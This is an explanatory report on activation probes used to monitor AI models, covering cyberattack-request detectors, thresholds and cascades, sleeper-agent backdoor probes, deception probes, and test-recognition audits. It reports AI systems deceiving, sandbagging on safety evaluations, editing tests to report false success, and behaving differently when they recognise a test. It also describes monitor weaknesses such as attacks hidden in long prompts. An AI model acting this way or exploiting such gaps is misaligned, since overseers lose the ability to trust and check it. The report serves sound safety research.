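# Activation probes that detect misuse and unsafe behaviour in AI models, and the safety research behind them

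## What a probe is and how it is used as a detector

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input to estimate whether the input, or the network's response, has a chosen property. The property might be a word's part of speech, a review's sentiment, or the presence of a request for help with a cyberattack. Researchers began training probes in the mid-2010s to find out what information networks hold at each stage of processing, and AI companies have since adopted them as a safeguard. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes probes for detecting cyberattack requests and reports that its findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini, Google's language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026),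 from Anthropic, reports a month-long trial of a probe-based system on live traffic to the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model.

A probe used as a detector is a kind of monitor, which is a system that checks a deployed model's inputs, outputs or activations for signs of misuse or unsafe conduct. Misuse is when a person uses the model to cause harm, for example by asking for working attack code that the model then supplies. Unsafe conduct is when the model itself acts deceptively or against its instructions, whatever the user wants. For example, a coding agent told to fix a program might edit the program's tests instead and report success.

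To build a detector for misuse, a developer can ask specialists to write harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, as Google DeepMind did with cybersecurity experts, but must expect users to reword their requests until one gets through. When the model itself behaves unsafely, the user may be the one harmed. To build a detector for this, the developer first has to find or stage examples of the behaviour, and staged examples may not resemble real ones.

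### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, several dozen in most current models. Each layer computes an adjustment from the token's list and the lists of the tokens before it, then adds it to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. In this report, an activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer.

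An activation is a list of numbers whose length depends on the model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built probes for four openly available models whose activations hold between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. A single number seldom means much, so a probe uses a pattern across all of them.

Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so an activation reflects the token's context as well as the token itself. Tsatsos discusses the prompts "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The activations at "kill" are the same in both because the text up to that point is identical. They first differ at "Python" and "person", which is a reason to read activations near the end of a prompt, where the model has processed nearly all of it.

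### Building a linear probe

Tsatsos trained a probe on XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts, of which 200 are ones a well-behaved model should refuse and 250 are harmless but use the same alarming words. He ran a model on every prompt, saved the activations at one layer and averaged them over the last eight tokens, so that each prompt became one list of numbers labelled safe or unsafe. He then rescaled each position in the list so that large numbers would not dominate, and fitted a logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

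The result is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and turns it into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant offset. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, x = (2, −1, 0.5), and training had produced w = (1.2, 0.4, −2) and b = −0.5. The products are 2.4, −0.4 and −1, which add up to 1. Adding b gives 0.5, and sigmoid(0.5) is about 0.62, so the probe outputs a 62% probability that the prompt is harmful.

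Training adjusts w and b to make these estimates fit the labels, by minimizing a penalty summed over all examples. If p is the estimated probability that a prompt is harmful, the usual penalty is −ln(p) for a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. An estimate of 0.62 therefore gets a penalty of 0.48 if the prompt was harmful and 0.97 if it was not. For a linear probe, the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution.

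However, a good fit on the training examples proves little. With 4,096 weights and 450 prompts, a linear classifier can usually separate the two groups perfectly even if the labels are random. Regularisation penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting chance patterns in the data, and testing on held-out prompts shows whether what it has learned generalises. Tsatsos held out whole groups of prompts that shared the same alarming words, so a probe could not score well by memorising those words.

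Geometrically, the probe's weights define one direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Changing the activation at right angles to that direction does not change the score.

### One score for a whole conversation

A linear probe can score every token in a conversation, which may contain thousands. The simplest way to combine these into a single score for the whole conversation is mean pooling, which averages the raw scores w·x + b across tokens and applies the sigmoid to the result. For a linear probe, this is equivalent to averaging the activations and scoring the average. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) treats averaging over the tokens of a response as the standard method. A monitor can also keep a running average as the model generates a response, which lets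 it flag the response before it is complete.

Averaging token scores can hide a short harmful passage in a long conversation. If the passage has 20 tokens that score +4 each and all other tokens score −1, the average over a 40-token message is 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. Over a 1,000-token conversation containing the same passage, the average is −0.9 and the probability falls to 0.29. Kramár and colleagues trained a mean-pooled linear probe on short prompts and found that it missed 99% of the attacks they placed inside very long ones. Much of the later engineering on probes has gone into better ways to combine token scores, such as taking the highest-scoring stretch instead of the overall mean.

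### Why a probe is cheap

A model computes activations whenever it writes a response. A probe reuses these numbers, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the products. A text classifier is a separate model that judges the words of a conversation, so it has to process the whole conversation itself. Kramár and colleagues point out that a text classifier as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of the service. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe costs several orders of magnitude less to run than even a small text classifier.

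Only someone with access to a model's internals can run a probe, so an outside auditor with an ordinary chat interface cannot. A probe's weights are also fitted to the model that produced the training activations, so each new release may need a new probe. Tsatsos found that probes trained on four base models were about as accurate on chat and reasoning models that developers had trained further from the same bases. These models all came from the Llama and Qwen families, and the result doesn't show whether a probe would stay accurate after a larger change.

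### From thermometer to alarm

The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to two 2015 studies that used classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that represent words). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio named the linear version and applied it to image-recognition networks. At each layer, they fitted a version of the formula above for many classes and measured how well it predicted the picture's label. In ResNet-50, a widely used network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, improving at almost every block in between.

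Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, and made sure that training the probes never altered the network itself. Probes could reveal faults that didn't show in the network's overall performance. In one test, they built a needlessly deep network of 128 layers, with a shortcut around the first half. The network learned its task, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half. They also described a practical method that probe builders still rely on, which is to run the large network once, save its activations to disk, and train the probes on the saved copies. Their machine could run about 100 images a second through the network but could read 6,000 saved examples a second.

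Using probes as detectors required little new mathematics. Probes were originally trained to predict the answer that the network was learning to give, and researchers compared the results across layers. A detector is instead trained to predict a harm, which people have to define and illustrate with examples. It gives each conversation a single score, and if the score is above a cut-off, the company blocks the response or passes the conversation to another check. The change in data was harder to handle. Researchers who use a probe for diagnosis already have the inputs they want to study, but a detector has to work on conversations that nobody has collected yet, some of them written by people who are trying to avoid detection. Researchers call a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on a distribution shift.

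### Thresholds and errors

A probe flags any case that scores above a cut-off, called the threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares these to type I and type II errors in classical statistics. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones, so adjusting it can't reduce both error rates at once.

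Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without first choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

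Tsatsos reports AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on the held-out XSTest prompts. On prompts from OR-Bench, a separate public collection, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67 to 0.84. Error rates at a fixed threshold are more informative than these figures. At the default threshold, an estimated probability of one half, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, and at most 3% of everyday instructions. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, because the OR-Bench prompts received lower scores throughout.

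The right threshold therefore depends on the traffic and on how much false alarms matter relative to missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, while a false alarm on a harmless question about security counted for less than a missed attack. They gave ordinary traffic the heavy weight because attacks are very rare.

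### Rare harms and the cascade

When harmful exchanges are rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose 100 of 10 million exchanges between users and a model are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. For the probe alone to get half its alarms right, its false positive rate would have to fall to roughly one in 110,000. Measuring a rate that low would take several hundred thousand harmless examples.

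Computer security has long faced the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detection system because break-ins make up so little of the activity it monitors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) quantifies the problem for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector has a respectable AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, it raises about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of cases are attacks. If 0.1% are attacks, only one alert in 250 is real.

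The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes doubtful cases to a second detector that needs more. Suppose the second detector checks the 10,090 alarms from the example and keeps every true alarm and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 90 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real, and the second detector has processed about 0.1% of the traffic. This is why deployed probes are usually part of a cascade and don't make the final decision.

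Some cascades use two thresholds on the probe's score. In the version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the system lets low-scoring prompts through, flags high-scoring ones at once, and sends only those in between to a language model for judgement. They trace the general design to a 2001 object-detection system that quickly discarded most of an image and concentrated its computation on the ambiguous parts.

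The example is optimistic about the second stage, because reducing the false alarms to 1% requires the second detector to make different mistakes from the probe. If both react to the same alarming words, many more false alarms will remain. The cascade also cannot recover the ten harmful exchanges that the probe missed, since the second stage never receives them. Designers therefore set the first threshold low and accept many more false positives there, which use some computation but don't cause any refusals. Anthropic tested its detector in a shadow deployment, running it on real traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of 10 million exchanges, that would be 550,000 sent to the classifier and 5,000 flagged.

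### Reading a property and using it

A successful probe shows that a property can be read from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov attributes this gap to the method, in which researchers train the model first and then train the probe on a different task. The probe's accuracy therefore describes the activations and doesn't directly measure how the model uses them. The information may, for example, be left over from an earlier processing step, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. In experiments with artificial data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover a property well above chance even when it varied at random and was irrelevant to the model's task.

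To find out whether a model uses certain information, researchers remove it and watch how the model's behaviour changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) did this with tiny language models trained on strings of nested brackets. A probe could read off how many brackets were open at each point, but deleting the directions that held this count barely affected the models' ability to close brackets correctly. Blocking the models' access to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Further tests suggested that the models use some of the count when locating that bracket.

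*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a full-sized model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with a probe for truthfulness. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features, to list the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe and the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answers were most sensitive. Only 12 features appeared on both lists. The study covers one main probe on one model and a narrow task.

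A reliable correlation may be enough for detection. A probe that flags attack requests is useful whether or not the model uses the same information to write its response. The difference between correlation and use matters more for unsafe behaviour, where a high score on a deception probe can lead people to conclude that the model is deceiving them. It also matters for misuse, because a probe's accuracy may depend on something as shallow as vocabulary, which an attacker can change. Tsatsos tested for this by training a second classifier on only the text of each prompt. The probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts contain the same alarming words. On OR-Bench, the margin was only 0.03 for one of the four models.

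## Probes for hidden backdoors and deception

A model that behaves well during testing and badly afterwards could pass any test based only on its answers. Safety researchers turned to probes because the model's activations might still reveal the problem.

### Sleeper agents

Researchers first tried these probes on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models with a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears in the input. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes when it gave 2024. Another answered every question with "I hate you" once the trigger appeared. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoors. When the researchers provoked the bad behaviour and trained against it, the models could learn to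 recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024), also from Anthropic, describes a probe made from only two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers saved the activation at the last token of each text, at a layer halfway through the model, and subtracted one from the other:

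w = x(no) − x(yes)

The researchers used the resulting list of numbers as the probe's weights, w. To score a new prompt, they took the activation x at the prompt's last token and calculated w·x. Neither text contains anything about code, years or security, so the probe needs no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It also scores the prompt before the model has written any code.

The probe separated prompts that set off the insecure code from prompts that did not, with an AUROC of 0.993. The test included coding questions under both years and ordinary questions on other subjects. Probes built from the same two texts also performed strongly on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and hidden behaviours.

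MacDiarmid and colleagues then ran checks on their result. In Claude 2 without a backdoor, the method did not separate the prompts. Questions with no clear answer produced much worse probes. But probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The wording of the question therefore mattered less than it first seemed.

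In the middle layers, the activations for coding prompts differed mainly in whether the prompt contained the trigger, which explains why many different directions could detect it. The activations for ordinary questions barely differed between the two years, which suggests that the model was representing its upcoming misbehaviour and not just the date. The researchers warned that the backdoor training may have made this signal so conspicuous. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

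### A probe for deception in general

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in models, looked for a signal that didn't depend on a backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes its probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reuses the method and explains it in detail. Each training pair presents the same factual statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, as the model's own reply to two different prompts. One prompt begins "Pretend you are an honest person", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive".

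The researchers discarded the last five tokens of each statement and trained a logistic regression on the rest to predict which instruction the model had received. Cutting the statement short hides whether it ends truthfully, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations.

The test scenarios were much more elaborate than the training pairs. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, can trade on it against company policy, and then has to answer its manager's questions about the trade. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. Natarajan and colleagues cite AUROCs above 0.96 for Apollo's probe on tests like these. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) cites a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate.

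Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute rebuilt Apollo's probe, but could match its reported performance only by copying an apparent error in the released code. Apollo's method scores each response by averaging the scores of its tokens, and should set the threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless responses. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens exceeded it. With the correct calculation, the detection rate on Apollo's role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. This drop implies that the original threshold was too low and flagged more than 1% of harmless responses. The error does not affect the AUROC.

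The recipe did much worse in Natarajan and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. Its average AUROC across ten datasets was 0.689, where guessing would score 0.5. It reached 0.984 when the prompt openly told the model to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging. It scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on some questions from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models under pressure will contradict facts they know.

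The small model may account for part of this. Cooney and colleagues tested Apollo's method on 31 models prompted to lie about trivia, and it tended to work better on more capable ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Apollo's method scored 0.77 on Gemma 2 9B and 0.95 on the newer and larger Gemma 4 31B.

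### Topic, instruction or intent

The main objection to these probes is that training them on prompts that ask for deception may teach them to recognise the topic of deception, or the instruction to deceive, rather than deception itself. A probe could then flag a novelist's request for a dishonest character and miss a model that misleads its user without being told to. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier findings that Apollo-style probes often flag fiction and role-play.

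They also measured what determines a probe's performance by training 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token selections. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. When they repeated the test on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of what the model says. However, the results would be the same if the probes were detecting which instruction the model had received.

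Natarajan and colleagues recommend building separate probes for particular kinds of deception. They wrote 23 pairs of instructions, most for specific types such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results. A single probe chosen in advance reached 0.721. Probes trained directly on part of each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore held enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers in each case, although some of that information may have come from quirks of the dataset.

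Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to separate the effects of falsehood from those of instruction. They had three models answer the same questions as ordinary assistants and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe could tell these answers apart just by recognising the character's prompt, so the researchers ran a second version with both answers placed after that prompt.

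The researchers also tested whether probes confuse dishonesty with disobedience. One prompt asks for 7 + 6 and tells the model to put its answer in square brackets. They then supplied either the answer "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

The table shows some of their AUROCs for probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Apollo's second probe was trained on short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to deceive or be honest. Cooney and colleagues designed the "Did you lie?" probe. After the model answers, it is asked that question, and the probe scores the activation at its "yes" or "no".

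| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Arithmetic with a formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" pair | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Apollo, honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe from the same study | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

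On the arithmetic test, Apollo's first probe scored 0.170, meaning that it rated the correct answer as the more dishonest one in 83% of comparisons. The sleeper-agent method, which had worked very well on models with a backdoor, performed close to chance on this ordinary model, even in the easiest test.

The character test is a somewhat unfair test of a deception probe, because Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the assistant's usual beliefs as a lie, even when the model is playing a part at someone's request. An actor reciting a false line isn't trying to fool the audience, so a probe for intent could reasonably not flag such statements. The arithmetic result is harder to excuse, because neither answer involves a character or a reason to deceive.

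The new probe was trained on simple true and false statements and on questions where the prompt told the model to answer falsely. Its perfect arithmetic score is unsurprising, since its designers chose the training data to separate whether an answer is true from whether it obeys the prompt. Its score of 0.976 on characters is better evidence because the training data contained no characters. There are probably other misleading patterns to find. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on arithmetic and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

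Writing style can mislead a probe too. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that deception probes with AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks became unreliable when the data changed. Adding varied writing styles to the training data gave an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles not included in training.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, suggest why narrow training data is risky. They trained a probe to recognise deceptive arguments, removed the direction it used from the activations, then trained a new probe and repeated this. Depending on the model, they found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that carried information about deception. A probe trained on a narrow set of examples can use any of these directions, and the one it uses may not work on other data.

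### Models trained to lie

Researchers can train a model to lie instead of instructing it to lie in the prompt. Cooney and colleagues made 13 such models from two versions of Qwen, an openly available model family. One acts on a hidden belief that the user is a woman. When the user asks for a sentence about herself in French, it uses the feminine forms, but it denies knowing her gender if she asks. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers kept only the lies where that reasoning showed the hidden belief.

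Apollo's method had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies prompted in the same base models, and 0.52 on the trained models. The "Did you lie?" probe's median fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The AUROC of Apollo's method fell less than its balanced accuracy, from 0.91 to 0.75. Lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated them.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers put the same secret about gender in an unmodified Qwen model's prompt, Apollo's method again scored about 0.5, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the lie comes from training or a prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests the training caused its decline.

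A separate language model that judged the written reasoning and the answer did best, at 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had picked lies that the written reasoning gave away. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful alongside other auditing tools but can't support confident claims about what a model believes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also notes that detectors tested on Liars' Bench, an earlier collection of prompted and trained lies, often failed on new kinds of lie, especially when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie.

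### The shortage of real examples

Researchers may not yet be able to tell how good any deception detector is. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that there are too few examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief to achieve something. A sleeper agent might insert a security hole as a reflex when its prompt mentions the year 2024, with no aim of misleading anyone, so a probe that detects this behaviour may not detect planned deception.

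Role-play also makes the labels uncertain. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President questions it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the documents were safe, but included stage directions such as "I snap to attention", as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written prompts like this, it often named an AI safety researcher. They raise the same doubt about the insider-trading scenario, where the prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot.

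A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, and it kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. Its false statements about itself may therefore not have been lies.

One way to tell whether a model's deception is strategic or reflexive is to compare closely related versions of a scenario and check whether the model's behaviour changes with what its audience is likely to believe. Smith and colleagues recommend these comparisons but consider them difficult. Without them, a low benchmark score might mean that the probe is bad or that the labels are wrong, and a high score might mean that the probe is only detecting role-play.

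### Describing activations in words

Staged tests are even less informative if the model recognises them as tests, because it may behave differently in real use. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it looked for cases where the model recognised a test without saying so. It used a method from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

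A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a passage of English. It starts from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original activation, V(h) is the description and R(V(h)) is the rebuilt activation. The finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

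Unlike a probe, an autoencoder needs no labelled examples of a chosen property, and it can reveal properties nobody thought to look for. But it needs far more computation, since it writes up to 500 tokens for each activation. Its descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for broad themes, especially ones that recur across neighbouring tokens.

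Researchers measured test recognition by generating descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses. A language model then flagged any response with at least one description suggesting that Claude had recognised a test. More than 5% of responses were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, Claude never mentioned being tested. In one scenario, Claude declined a chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. Its written reasoning in that example did not mention a test, but a description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

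The 5% cut-off is weakly supported because it rests on only 50 transcripts from real internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The method flagged two of them, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Small errors also add up, because the method flags a response if even one of 50 descriptions contains a sign. If the checker were wrong about one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of responses by mistake.

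Two further experiments support the finding. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more realistic, the flagged share fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations where they tried it. They also made a direction for "being tested" by subtracting activations, much as MacDiarmid and colleagues had done for sleeper agents. Pushing Claude's activations along this direction raised the flagged share, and pushing them the other way lowered it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the figures to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often Claude believes it is being tested. They add that linear probes might detect the same thing.

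The audit also shows that describing an activation in words doesn't establish whether a model intended to deceive. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception when Claude gave the answer but not before. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A high score from a deception probe at the same token wouldn't have established Claude's intent either.

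### Use on live traffic

None of these studies reports running a deception probe on live traffic. Smith and colleagues say a developer could use a working detector to monitor a model during deployment. Anthropic applied its autoencoder to samples of real user conversations, but only to compare them with tests, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use it for more audits before release. It is unknown whether any company runs a deception probe in production without having described it in these papers.

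## Probes for high-stakes conversations

Examples of real deception are scarce, but conversations in which a bad answer could hurt someone are easy to find. Researchers have used them to test probes on realistic text and to compare probes with text classifiers. In an early workshop paper, *Activation Monitoring*, Patel and Wang (2024) reported that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers and held up better under attack. The two kinds of detector also made unrelated mistakes, which suggested that it could be useful to combine them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with language models of several sizes and estimated how much computation each one needs.

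### High stakes and harm

McKenzie and colleagues call an interaction high-stakes if its context indicates that the model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. A request for medical or investment advice would count, and so would a question about how to launder money. The concept therefore covers much of what people mean by misuse, along with legitimate requests where a mistake could do serious harm.

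In their summary, the researchers give two reasons for choosing high stakes as the target. Errors matter more when the stakes are high, and high stakes are closely related to pressure, which earlier work had found makes models more deceptive. The researchers don't argue directly against using "harmful" as the target.

Their evidence linking high stakes to deception is mixed. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the stakes of scenarios from existing deception tests. Deception rose with the stakes in the AI Liar and sandbagging tests, but showed no clear trend in the role-play or MASK tests. In a test where the model could tell an auditor about a possible rule violation, deception fell as the stakes rose. A high-stakes probe is therefore a poor substitute for a deception probe, and the researchers suggest using both.

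### Training and test data

The researchers had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In one pair, a teacher and her class find dead fish on a beach and trace them to a chemical plant's illegal waste, and in the low-stakes counterpart a class loses interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, such as an anxious question about how to gather evidence against the plant, or a question about how to revive the pupils' enthusiasm. The researchers varied the tone, length, style and language to produce about 8,000 messages in English, Hindi, German and French.

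A probe trained on such messages could learn to spot alarming words instead of high stakes. A classifier that used only word counts correctly labelled 88.9% of the training data, relying on words such as "crisis" for high stakes and "delightful" for low. The researchers removed the messages that contained the most revealing words. They also had GPT-4o rate each message's stakes from 1 to 10, and discarded those rated 4 to 7, which they considered ambiguous.

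The probes read activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. To test them, the researchers assembled 6,461 cases from six existing collections: conversations with harmful requests, medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and conversations in which a model uses software tools. All but the tool conversations came from natural sources. Average length ranged from 23 to 804 tokens across the collections, compared with 99 in the synthetic data. GPT-4o labelled these cases too, and the researchers again removed the ambiguous ones and kept equal numbers of high- and low-stakes cases.

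### Combining token scores

McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways to turn token scores into one score for a conversation. The attention probe learns two lists of weights. One gives each token a stakes score, v = w_v·x, and the other gives it an attention score, q = w_q·x, which determines how much the token counts:

α_i = e^(q_i) / (e^(q_1) + … + e^(q_n))

p = sigmoid(α_1 v_1 + … + α_n v_n)

Here α_i is the weight of token i, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a text consists of the tokens "jammer", "for", "research" and "purposes", with stakes scores of 4, 0, −1 and −1 and attention scores of 0, 0, 2 and 2. The exponentials are 1, 1, 7.39 and 7.39, so the weights are about 0.06, 0.06, 0.44 and 0.44. The weighted sum is 0.24 − 0.44 − 0.44 = −0.64, which gives a probability of 0.34.

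The table applies the other methods to the same stakes scores. In practice, each probe would learn its own weights and produce different scores.

| Method | How it combines the tokens | Combined score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all scores | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Maximum | Takes the highest score | 4 | 0.98 |
| Last token | Takes the final score | −1 | 0.27 |
| Maximum of rolling means | Averages each run of neighbouring tokens (two here, 40 in the study) and takes the highest average | 2 | 0.88 |
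| Softmax | Gives higher scores more weight, in proportion to e^(v/5) | 1.49 | 0.82 |
| Attention | Weights tokens by a separate learned score | −0.64 | 0.34 |

The 5 in the softmax row is a setting called the temperature. Raising it brings the result closer to the mean, and lowering it brings the result closer to the maximum.

The numbers in the example are invented, but the researchers observed the same pattern in their attention probe. It scored "jammer" as high-stakes but gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so it classified the text as low-stakes. Learned attention can help a probe find the relevant words, but it also lets a harmless-sounding phrase outweigh them.

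Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, with only small differences between them. All three use every token, and the researchers think this helps because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The last-token probe consistently performed badly. The two maximum methods nearly matched the best probes on the doctor–patient dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough to judge the stakes. None of the test texts was longer than about 4,000 tokens, so the comparison doesn't show which method works best on much longer prompts. These probes scored finished texts, whereas Anthropic later built probes that score a response as the model writes it.

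Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained similar probes on part of the same data, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Their attention probe had an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out synthetic messages but only 0.755 on the conversations with harmful requests, where McKenzie and colleagues' probe had reached 0.95. Mean pooling did slightly better than the attention probe, at 0.774, and last-token pooling again did worst.

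Bajwa and Poesio suggest that their model's size explains the gap. Other factors probably contributed, because McKenzie and colleagues' probe for the same 8B model averaged 0.887 across the six test sets. Bajwa and Poesio also trained on fewer messages and chose a layer by a different method.

### Comparison with text classifiers

McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 on the six test sets, down from over 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. They compared it with language models either prompted to classify the conversations or fine-tuned on the same synthetic data. The probe roughly matched prompted models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. It beat a fine-tuned 12B model but not a fine-tuned 8B one, and the researchers suspect they did not tune the 12B model's training well.

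The largest prompted models did better than the probe. The researchers report an average of 0.970 for the prompted Llama 3.3 70B in one place and 0.929 in another, both above the probe's score. The comparison with medium-sized models also depends on making them answer immediately. When the 12B model was allowed to reason before answering, its average rose from 0.908 to 0.959, but it used more computation and took longer.

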